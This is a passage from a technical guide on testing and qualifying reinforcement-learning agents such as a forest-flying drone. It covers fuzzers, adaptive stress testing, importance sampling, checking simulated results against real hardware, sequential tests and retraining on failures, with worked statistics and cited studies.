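2. Pick a seed and change it slightly, for example by moving a tree 20 cm.
3. Run the agent and record any crash.
4. Put the new case in the pool if it looks promising, then pick again.

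Methods differ mainly in which test cases they prioritise. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them. MDPFuzz concentrates on cases in which a small change has a large effect on the agent's reward. CureFuzz favours unfamiliar cases, measuring unfamiliarity by how badly a neural network predicts them. SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if it resembles previous ones. QDFuzz looks for crashes that differ in behaviour. The fifth method, which the paper calls G-Model, trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators, to produce unusual test cases.

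### Adaptive stress testing

Fuzzers may find failures that are possible but extremely unlikely. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. A second learner, the adversary, controls the disturbances during an episode while the agent under test flies the drone or steers the ship. Sitorus and colleagues give its aim as:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the episode ending in failure}$$

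Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance at time step *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation. The adversary receives a reward for causing a failure. If the episode ends without one, it receives a penalty that grows with its distance from a failure. At every other step, its reward is log Pr(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary learns to cause failures with likely disturbances where it can.

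Suppose the gusts in five successive time steps are independent and normally distributed. The drone might hit a tree after one gust of five standard deviations and four steps of average wind, or after five gusts of two standard deviations. The log-probabilities of these two sequences differ by (5² − 5 × 2²) / 2 = 2.5, so the five moderate gusts are about 12 times as likely. A search for the strongest single gust would miss this more likely failure.

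The result depends on the probability model for the disturbances, and an adversary with too much freedom can produce absurd scenarios. In earlier ship tests, the adversary controlled another vessel's acceleration directly, and the vessel sometimes chased the ship under test in ways no real crew would. A later version let the adversary choose only waypoints that led towards the vessel's destination, but it found only near-collisions. Sitorus and colleagues therefore gave the adversary several ships to control and added rewards that discourage abrupt turns. Testers can reuse the trained adversary on another version of the collision-avoidance system.

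Even a perfect search for the most likely failure would not give the failure rate. A thousand slightly different gust sequences might each lead to the same crash, and the most likely sequence would account for only a small part of the probability of that crash.

### Six methods with 12 hours each

Kang and colleagues ran the five fuzzers and plain random testing for 12 hours on each of three simulated tasks, and repeated every run five times. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. In CARLA, a detailed traffic simulator, the agent drives a car. In 1,000 random tests, the agents had failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time, respectively. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes, with the share of all tests in brackets.

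| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

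MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but random testing came second on the two simpler tasks and was only 2% behind on MountainCar. Speed explains much of random testing's strong showing. On BipedalWalker, it ran about ten tests a second, while SeqDivFuzz took up to four seconds per test and ran out of seeds within eight hours. In CARLA, where a test took around 20 seconds with any method, the time spent choosing cases mattered much less. The time spent on guidance also qualifies STARLA's advantage over random testing, because a comparison with equal numbers of episodes leaves it out.

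The share of tests that end in a crash is not a failure rate, because it depends on the testing method. In CARLA, random testing gave 6.6%, close to the agent's measured failure rate of 7.2%, while MDPFuzz gave 15.2% for the same agent.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes critical as tasks get harder, citing QDFuzz's rise to second place in CARLA. QDFuzz averaged 38 more crashes than random testing there, but this is weak evidence because the standard error of its average over five runs is about 60. The evidence for MDPFuzz is stronger, although its CARLA results also varied widely.

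The counts also overstate how many different problems the fuzzers found. Two crashes count as distinct if they differ in the seed or the path that followed. In MountainCar, the fuzzers changed only the car's starting position, so thousands of crashes could start in a few short stretches of the valley. To measure variety, the team grouped similar crashes automatically. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into only two groups of behaviour, compared with an average of 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model.

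In CARLA, the method that found the most crashes found the least variety, but fewer crashes did not always mean more variety. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz covered eight groups of terrain but found only two ways of falling, compared with 13 for MDPFuzz and 15.8 for random testing. A team that wants a list of failure modes should count groups of behaviour, because very different terrain can make a robot fall in the same way.

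The methods had almost no crash-causing seeds in common. If two independent searches each found 100 failures and 50 were the same, a standard estimate of the total would be 100 × 100 / 50, or 200. With only one in common, the estimate would be 10,000. Fuzzers do not search independently, so the formula cannot give a reliable total here, but the small overlap suggests that together they missed many failures. Different seeds may still have exposed the same underlying fault. A team should run at least two different methods and include random testing, which takes little compute and does not favor particular seeds.

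Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to retrain the walking agent and to train a crash predictor.

### Failures that cannot happen, and failures that a check discards

A search can find a failure in a situation that the system could never reach. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, a 2024 Army-funded study by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, describes three searches on a neural network that steers a car to follow another car in a simulator. One search was for inputs that would make the network turn when the car was already in the right position and pointing straight ahead. It found several, but none could occur in the simulation.

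The other two searches changed the leading car's driving. One minimised the distance between the cars and found manoeuvres that led to collisions. The other maximised the following car's distance from the centre of the road and found manoeuvres that made it leave the road. These failures were real in the simulator because every input to the network came from a simulated drive. Searching over events in the surroundings is therefore a safer way to find realistic failures than searching directly over the network's inputs, provided the events are plausible.

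Kang and colleagues had thousands of traffic scenes, too many to check by hand for impossible cases, so they ran a second, independently trained agent in every case. They counted a crash as the fault of the agent under test only if the second agent completed the same task, which showed that the task was possible.

If both agents fail, the case may be impossible, but it may also be realistic but difficult. Both agents might hit a child who runs into the road, even though a careful driver would have slowed down in time. Two agents trained in the same simulator can also share a weakness. The check discards all such cases, so it tends to remove the hardest situations.

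In CARLA, the agent under test failed 7.2% of random tests and the second agent failed 2.5%. If the agent under test also failed every test that the second agent failed, the check would discard about a third of the failures of the agent under test. In MountainCar and BipedalWalker, the second agent failed no random tests, so the check probably discarded few ordinary cases.

Discarding these cases is reasonable when comparing fuzzers, but a team qualifying an agent should list them separately and examine at least a sample. Cases that no controller could survive belong outside the operating limits, and the rest are failures of the agent. The check does not remove cases that are possible but almost never occur, so the team still has to estimate frequencies.

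### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling*, which RL-STPA also proposes, gives each failure a weight to correct for the oversampling of dangerous cases. If testers draw case *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and it occurs in service with probability *p*(*x*), the estimated failure rate is:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,C_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

*C* is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The weight *W* reduces the influence of cases that the tests include too often and increases the influence of cases they include too rarely. On average, the estimate equals the true failure rate as long as *q* is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

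Suppose strong gusts hit 0.1% of a drone's flights, and the agent fails in 5% of those flights and 0.001% of all others. Its overall failure rate is:

$$0.001 \times 0.05 + 0.999 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00006$$

That is 6 failures in 100,000 flights. A random sample of 10,000 flights would include about ten strong gusts and have a 55% chance of containing no failures. The team could instead fly half of its 10,000 test flights in strong gusts.

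| | Flights with strong gusts | Other flights |
|---|---|---|
| Share in service | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected failures in 5,000 flights | 250 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The agent now fails in about 2.5% of the test flights, more than 400 times the true rate, and the weights correct for this. The table also shows that the estimate is right on average but usually slightly too low. In 95% of such tests, the agent has no failures in the 5,000 ordinary flights, so the estimate is about 5 in 100,000 and leaves out the contribution of ordinary flying. In most of the remaining tests, a single ordinary failure raises the estimate to about 25 in 100,000.

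Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that the estimate varies least if *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) times the square root of the failure probability in case *x*. In this example, 6.6% of the test flights should have strong gusts, rather than half. With this division, the team needs about a fifth as many flights as in random testing for the same precision. The reduction is limited because a sixth of the failures occur in ordinary flights, where the testers cannot predict which flights will fail.

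An estimated failure rate can also be far below its upper confidence bound. After 5,000 ordinary flights without a failure, the 95% bound on the failure rate in ordinary flying is 6 in 10,000, ten times the estimated rate for all flights. Clopper–Pearson bounds don't work with weighted failures because they require plain counts. A team can bound the failure rate separately for each kind of flight and combine the results, or use a bound designed for weighted samples, such as the one proposed in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). In this example, proving a low rate would still require tens of thousands of ordinary flights.

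### If the gust frequency is wrong

The weights are correct only if the team knows how often each condition occurs. If the drone meets strong gusts ten times as often as the team believed, almost the whole estimate must be multiplied by ten.

| True share of flights with strong gusts | Failures per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 6 |
| 1% | 51 |

With a pass mark of one failure in 10,000 flights, the agent passes if 0.1% of flights meet gusts and fails badly if 1% do. Simulating more flights would not reveal an error in this share, because it would only make the estimate of the 5% failure probability in gusts more precise.

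The remedy is better weather data. To estimate the gust frequency to within about 20%, the team needs records of roughly 100 strong gusts. If gusts hit 0.1% of flights, that requires data equivalent to 100,000 flights. Without such records, the team should either use the highest gust frequency consistent with the data, or keep the drone on the ground when strong gusts are forecast and count the gusts that the forecast misses.

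### Learning where failures are likely

In the gust example, the testers knew which condition was dangerous. Testers usually have to find the dangerous conditions themselves, and a well-trained agent gives them few failures to learn from. One of the agents that Uesato and colleagues tested had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The agent had trained for 300,000 episodes, so a test as long as its training would have produced only about three falls.

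The testers trained a failure predictor on records from the agent's own training, when earlier versions of the agent failed much more often. The predictor received the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration, and estimated the probability of failure. To search for a failure, the testers drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictions to choose *q* and weighted the results.

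| Episodes needed | Simulated driving | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor made it 198 times faster to find a driving failure and 3,100 times faster to find a fall, but estimating the failure rates was only 14 times faster for driving and 34 times faster for falls. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to account for every common kind. The search speedups are medians over five agents, and the rate estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value in 95% of attempts.

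The predictor also helped the testers choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had no failures in random testing, so the testers could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen from the random tests.

If the predictor assigns a low probability to a kind of failure, the tests rarely include it and the estimated failure rate is usually too low. Uesato and colleagues argue that predictors trained on weaker agents tend to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. They also suggest running random tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they produce at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

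Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the predictor on a simulated car that had to brake on a road with slippery patches. In a search for ten failures, random testing took an average of 30,298 episodes to find each failure, the predictor took 24, and a statistical model of where earlier failures had occurred took 6. But the predictor's quality varied widely, because agents do not improve steadily during training and the failures of an early version may have little in common with those of the final one.

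*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by correcting the predictor as test results come in. It also draws a fixed share ε of the tests from normal conditions and the rest from conditions that the predictor rates as risky. This caps every weight at 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, a failure that the predictor missed counts for at most ten ordinary ones, so it is less likely to dominate the estimate. The fixed share also ensures that the tests eventually reach every kind of failure, but finding a rare one could take as long as it would with random testing.

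### A walking robot on bumpy ground

Weights are harder to control when testers change a disturbance at every time step, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If testers make each of 40 disturbances twice as likely as in service, the episode's weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method in which the probabilities depend on the current state, so testers can make disturbances more likely mainly in the states where they matter. On four simulated systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than random testing and other forms of importance sampling.

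*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a simulated four-legged robot. At each step, the test program chose a bump or dip from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height, and a learned risk model made dangerous ones more likely. Falls, hard knocks, getting stuck and running out of time counted as failures. From 119,990 weighted runs, the team estimated that the original agent failed 3.58 times in 10,000.

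Without weighting, the same number of runs would have produced about 43 failures, enough for a rough check of the estimate. That check would have been useful because the team used one risk model to choose training cases, to choose between two controllers, and to choose test cases. A danger that the model overlooked would be rare in all three. The estimate also applies only to bumps and dips from the team's list, and nobody has shown that real ground has the same mix.

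The team chose 1% of the terrain without regard to risk so that every kind of terrain remained possible. A piece of terrain rated harmless by the risk model can therefore have a weight of nearly 100, and the weights of two such pieces in one run can multiply to nearly 10,000. A failure in such a run could greatly change the estimate. To limit this effect, the team returned to ordinary sampling when the accumulated weight became too extreme.

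Testers can check for this problem with the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of trials if all the weights are the same and falls as the weight becomes concentrated in a few trials. He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, using a controller that had learned from demonstrations. The effective sample size was only 12.4. They estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original controller, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%.

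By comparison, six failures in 50 unweighted trials would give a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 5% to 24%. The weighted interval may be narrower because the team chose its trials well. It may also be too narrow, because the team calculated it by resampling the same 50 trials, which cannot include a heavily weighted failure that did not occur in them.

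## Checking simulated results on real hardware

Most of the failure rates so far came from simulators. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between how an agent behaves in the simulator and on the real machine, and running more simulated episodes does not reduce it. The error in a simulated failure rate has two parts:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat{p}_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}})$$

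Chance and inaccuracies in the simulator both cause error in a failure rate estimated from simulation. The error from chance shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, but the error from the simulator stays the same however many episodes are run. Suppose a forest drone fails in 0.1% of simulated flights and 1% of real ones. A million simulated flights would give a narrow 95% interval of about 0.094% to 0.106%, even though the real failure rate is ten times higher.

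Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because teams often test an agent in the same simulator they trained it in. The agent can learn behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors, as the robot arm did when it learned to drop its peg and grasp it again. That behaviour will also succeed in a test run in the same simulator.

### Where the gap comes from

| Source | What a simulator often gets wrong | Possible effect on the drone |
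|---|---|---|
| Contact | Friction, bending and bounce | A propeller guard slides off a simulated branch but catches on a real one |
| Airflow | Turbulence behind trunks and near the ground | One side of the drone drops as it passes the tree |
| Sensor timing | Different rates and delays for each sensor | The agent combines a new position with an old distance |
| Wear | Ageing motors, batteries and propellers | Full thrust is weaker than in training |
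| Other people | How they react to the machine | A walker steps aside into the drone's path |

Some of these errors are hard to see in the sensor data. For example, a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026).

Perturbation tests can test an agent against some of the differences between the simulator and real hardware, but only where the simulator models what causes them. For example, raising the speed of a steady simulated wind doesn't show how the agent handles turbulence.

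### Running the same case in both places

1. *Choose the cases.* Take some from well inside the tested envelope, some at its edge and some just beyond it. For the drone and a single tree, these might be winds of 2, 4.5 and 5.5 m/s.
2. *Run them on the hardware.* Record the actual wind, starting position and battery charge, and track the drone with instruments that do not depend on its own sensors.
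3. *Recreate each run in the simulator.* Use the recorded conditions, since the real wind will not have matched the plan.
4. *Compare* the outcomes, the trajectories and the order of difficulty.
5. *Revise* the simulator or the envelope.

Hardware tests inside the operating envelope show whether the agent's ordinary performance in simulation carries over. Tests at the edge are the most sensitive to simulation errors, because a small error in the simulated wind can move the point at which the agent starts to fail. Tests beyond the edge show how much margin the limit leaves.

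If 2 of 20 flights fail in simulation and 2 of 20 fail in reality, they may not be the same flights. Comparing trajectories also shows differences that don't appear in pass/fail results. A drone that clears the trunk by 1 m in simulation and by 0.3 m in reality succeeds both times, but the real flight nearly violated the separation limit. To compare the cases' order of difficulty in simulation and in reality, testers can use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. A simulator with the wrong failure rates but the right ranking is still useful for choosing which cases to fly. Testers should also repeat some cases to see how much the real flights vary.

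Two replays of the flight log help testers locate an error. In the first, they feed the recorded motor commands to the simulated drone without the agent. If the drone's simulated path differs from the real one, the simulated physics is probably wrong. In the second, they feed the recorded sensor readings to the agent. If its commands differ from those in the log, the cause is more likely to be timing or software.

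After correcting the simulator, the team has to repeat the simulated tests and check the results against new flights, not the ones it used for the correction. If the team can't correct the error, it should shrink the operating envelope to the conditions in which hardware trials support the simulated results.

### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) examined how well simpler tests predict the results of more realistic ones. They applied 72 perturbations to the camera images and laser scans of a Volkswagen Passat, first on recorded data, then on the car's own computers with replayed data, and finally on the moving car. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked vehicles and three curves. It ran two driving systems, one a neural network trained by imitation to steer from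 camera images and the other a conventional modular system that uses laser scans.

The replay stage removed perturbations too slow to use live. The limit was 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a laser scan, but two snow simulations averaged 22 and 36 seconds per scan. On the road, several perturbations had effects that were not apparent in the recorded data.

| Perturbation | On recorded data | On the moving car |
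|---|---|---|
| Objects pasted over the camera image | Average steering error of 0.25 | Steered too sharply and failed at the three highest of five severities |
| Raindrops on the camera image | Average steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Impulse noise in the laser scan | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three severities |
| Random thinning of the laser scan | Kept 74% of detections | Completed the route at the highest severity |

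The rank correlation between steering error on recorded data and failures on the road was 0.56. For the laser system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. None of the five camera perturbations that looked worst on recorded data was among the five worst on the road. For the laser system, two of the five were.

Much of the disagreement comes from feedback. On the road, a steering error moves the car and so changes the next image, which cannot happen with recorded data. The laser system also briefly stopped detecting parked cars, then detected them again in later scans. An average detection rate does not show these gaps, but a single one can cause a collision.

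The study compares results on recorded data with results on a real car. Recordings lack the feedback that a simulator includes, so the study does not measure a simulator's error. The team also reports only one outcome for each severity it tested on the car, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. To save trials, the team tested the highest severity first and tried lower ones only if the car failed, which can miss problems at lower severities. For example, a perturbation that draws outlines on the image did more harm at low severities on recorded data, but the team never tested those severities on the car because it passed at the highest one.

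### Letting a few real trials correct many simulated ones

Paired runs can also improve the estimate of the real failure rate. Let *Y* be 1 if a real flight fails and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be the simulated outcome of the same case. With *n* pairs and *N* further simulated flights *S*′, the estimate is:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \beta S_i\right) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S'_j$$

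With β = 1, this is *prediction-powered inference*, which adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes (real minus simulated) to the failure rate from the large simulation. Suppose 6% of 10,000 simulated drone flights fail, and the team flies 100 other cases both in simulation and on real hardware.

| | Real flight succeeds | Real flight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight succeeds | 87 | 5 |
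| Simulated flight fails | 1 | 7 |

In these 100 cases, the real drone fails 12% of the time and the simulated one 8%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (12% − 8%) = 10%. It is below 12% because the 100 cases happened to be harder than average, with a simulated failure rate of 8% rather than 6%. The standard error falls from 3.2 percentage points with the real flights alone to 2.4, about what 180 real flights would give without simulation.

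The *control variates* method uses the same formula but chooses β to minimise the variance. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the best value and the resulting variance, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results:

$$\beta = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)\operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

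They applied this method to a self-driving system at intersections, using 138 real drives, simulated reconstructions of the same drives and 781 further simulations. The real and reconstructed results had a correlation of 0.995. The method reduced the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%, making the estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. Even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%, because the number of simulations was limited.

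Savings in hardware trials are usually smaller. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) built a simulated copy of each real robot-arm set-up and needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials.

Where pairs are unavailable, a neural network can learn to predict real results from simulations, older versions of the agent and other sites. A separate set of real runs then corrects the network's errors. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) reduced the variance by up to 38.4% this way in *X4Val*. At that maximum, 100 real runs give about the same precision as 160 would without the network.

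All three methods need real runs drawn at random from the conditions of use, so the cases chosen at and beyond the edge of the envelope cannot be used for them.

### When pairing gains nothing

The reduction in variance depends on the square of the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. With unlimited simulation, the variance can fall by 81% at a correlation of 0.9, but by only 25% at 0.5. If β is fixed at 1 and outcomes vary equally in simulation and on hardware, a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than using the real trials alone.

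Luo and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot whose agent was trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. The correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was 0.07. Using 200 pairs and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. The reduction rose to 6% when the team used 40 of the pairs to train a correction to the simulated results. Luo and colleagues say that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but about 6% more would have been enough, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests.

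Pairing also does little to prove that failures are very rare. The real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the probability *m* that a flight succeeds in simulation and fails in reality:

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + m$$

If none of 100 real flights fails, the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on *m* is 3%, so the overall bound cannot fall below 3%, even if the simulated drone never fails in a million flights. The 100 real flights alone would give the same 3% bound. A claim of one failure in 10,000 flights that rests mainly on simulation therefore needs other evidence that the simulator includes the important causes of failure.

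### Using a simulator to find failures on hardware

A simulator may help testers find failures even if its estimated failure rates are inaccurate. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a cheap system to choose tests for an expensive one. Their method uses results from both systems to predict the risk in each untested case, and favours cases unlike those already tried. It updates the predictions after each batch of tests on the expensive system.

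The team reports up to twice as many failures as competing methods, but the benefit of the easier-to-run system depended on how well the two systems agreed. In a task based on recorded street scenes and their virtual copies, where the correlation was about 0.5, using the virtual scenes raised the share of tests that exposed a failure from 14% to 24%, with the same number of samples for the predictions. In a driving task with a correlation of about 0.15, the share fell slightly, from 35% to 32%, although the failures were a little more varied.

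Only one of the four tasks involved live hardware, a four-legged robot inside a square of cardboard boxes. About 60% of the 30 real trials exposed a failure, compared with 50% for an earlier method. The team repeated this comparison only twice, so the difference may be due to chance. But the new method found severe failures that the earlier one missed.

Apart from the differences in physics, the simulated robot used a reinforcement-learning agent, while the real one used the manufacturer's controller. Many of the real failures occurred because the robot stopped to avoid the boxes. These differences are acceptable in a study of search methods, but a qualification test has to run the same frozen agent in both places, and the simulator should include the enclosure.

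### Stopping hardware trials early

Hardware results arrive one at a time, so testers can use a sequential test and check for an answer after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one for comparing two controllers. The evidence *X* starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\right]$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, between 0 and 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier trials but not on the current one. If the new controller is no better, *X* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For 95% confidence (α = 0.05), testers can stop and declare the new controller better once *X* reaches 20.

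The same principle can test one agent against a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is a 5% failure rate and the team hopes the agent fails only 1% of the time. The evidence starts at 1, and testers multiply it by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. The agent passes when the evidence reaches 20, which takes 73 flights if none fail. Each failure adds about 39 successes to the requirement. A fixed test needs only 59 flights without a failure, but the sequential test lets the team continue after a failure without invalidating the result. An agent that really fails 1% of the time would pass after about 120 flights on average.

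The larger the difference between two controllers, the fewer trials it takes to detect. In the 2025 paper by Snyder and colleagues, two versions of a controller folded a towel in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and their sequential test would have separated them after 19 trials each. On another task, where the success rates were 59% and 68%, the test was still undecided after 100 trials each, and the team calculated that a reliable decision would require allowing for about 500.

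Giving partial credit for completed subtasks can further reduce the number of trials needed. On five hardware tasks, the 2026 test needed 286 trials with partial credit, the 2025 test needed 376 with success-or-failure scores, and a fixed plan used 500. Partial credit is useful for choosing between candidates, but not for the final check against the pass mark.

These robot-arm studies mostly tested controllers trained by imitation. The statistics still apply to reinforcement-learning agents because they use only the results of independent trials. The 2026 paper also compared reinforcement-learning agents on simulated tasks, where telling one pair of algorithms apart took between 8 and 267 episodes per agent. The reduction in trials may not carry over, since it depends on how much the controllers differ in performance.

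### From the test bench to restricted operation

A team should add real components in stages, so that it finds the least expensive failures first. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the real computer runs the agent while a simulator or recording supplies the sensor readings.

| Stage | What becomes real | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer and its software | The response takes longer than the longest delay at which the agent met the pass mark |
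| Tethered or enclosed flight | The drone, its sensors and the air around it | The drone fails in a case that it handled in simulation, or needs the tether or net to prevent an accident |
| Restricted operation | The site, the weather and normal tasks | The drone breaks the separation rule, leaves its permitted conditions or needs a person to take over |

The team can stop testing for safety at any time without making a false pass more likely, as long as the failed flight stays in the count. After a stop, it has to find the cause before flying again. A flight in which the operator takes over should also count as a failure, since an attentive operator could otherwise make a poor agent look reliable.

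The agent has to meet the pass mark for the next stage before moving to it. The evidence count then restarts at 1 because the conditions have changed. A tether adds weight and drag, and a net or wall can redirect the air from the rotors, so clean flights in an enclosure don't count as a sample of flights in a forest.

Within each stage, the team should start with mild conditions and increase the wind one level at a time. Starting with the worst conditions, as in the car study, requires fewer trials but takes the greatest risk first.

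Restricted operation also lets a team fly before it can prove a very low failure rate, because fewer people are exposed to a failure. For the six-minute delivery flight in the earlier example, a pass mark of 5% would meet the target for deaths on the ground if only one in 50,000 failing drones hit someone. This calculation leaves no allowance for motor or battery faults, and the team would need evidence that its fences and warning signs keep people out.

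## Retraining on failures and testing the new agent

Further training helps with only some causes of the failures found in testing. If the reward favours passing close to trees, for example, another million training flights will reinforce that behaviour.

### Finding the cause

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark of deliberately broken agents. Three of its examples involve an agent that cools a data centre. In the first, the agent was trained on summer weather but has to work in winter. In the second, a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. In the third, the agent has learned to switch its settings back and forth, which reduces energy use at each moment but breaks the temperature limits over several steps. An operator might see overheating servers in all three cases, but each needs a different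 repair.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training experience | Failures cluster in conditions that training rarely included, and another controller copes with them | Train in those conditions, in stages |
| Wrong reward | Unsafe episodes earn as much reward as safe ones | Change the reward or set a cost limit |
| A sensor that misses the danger | The agent succeeds when the simulator supplies the true reading | Fit a better sensor and retrain |
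| An impossible task | A reference controller with full information also fails | Narrow the operational design domain |

Testers can check for most of these causes by repeating the failed episodes with the same random seeds and changing one thing at a time. If a drone hits thin branches that its range-finder misses, they can add the branches to its readings and repeat the flight. They should look for programming errors first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hidden simulator bugs and mistakes in handling the end of an episode among the common reasons for failure, and further training does not fix either of them.

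Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that their forest drone had too little training in wind. This plausibly explains the failures at 9 m/s, but they report no tests of other explanations. The drone has no wind sensor, so the agent has to infer the wind from the drone's motion. Training a second agent that also receives the simulated wind speed would show how much the missing sensor matters. The task was possible even at 18 m/s, where the agent still got past the tree in 40% of flights.

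### Staged training and changes to the reward

*Staged training*, also called curriculum learning, starts with easy conditions and gradually makes them harder. An agent that starts in strong wind may crash too early in every episode to earn much reward to learn from. After the drone's original 20 million training steps, Senczyszyn and colleagues added stages of increasing wind, with 3 million steps at each level. If the levels were the four wind speeds used in the tests, the extra training totaled 12 million steps.

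An agent can lose earlier skills in later training stages, especially if the last stage contains only strong wind. Developers can reduce this risk by including some calm flights in every stage.

The team also changed the reward to penalize passing too close to obstacles. A small penalty may not change which behavior earns the higher return. In the earlier example of two agents, the one that swung wide earned an average return of 80 and the one that cut close earned about 94. A penalty that reduces the second agent's average return by less than about 14 points would still leave it ahead.

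A cost limit avoids having to guess the penalty. Imrie and colleagues describe this option, in which training adjusts the weight on safety violations. A common form is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

*J*_R is the average return of agent π, *J*_C is its average safety cost per episode, and *d* is the limit on *J*_C. The weight λ rises while *J*_C is above *d* and falls while it is below, at a rate set by η. The team can take *d* from the hazard analysis, but it still has to test for bad individual episodes because *d* limits only the average.

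### The drone after retraining

In their 2025 slides, Senczyszyn and colleagues report that adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. Their 2026 paper describes the extra training but omits the results for lack of space. The slides also list an improved reward among the countermeasures, so the gain may not come from the wind training alone.

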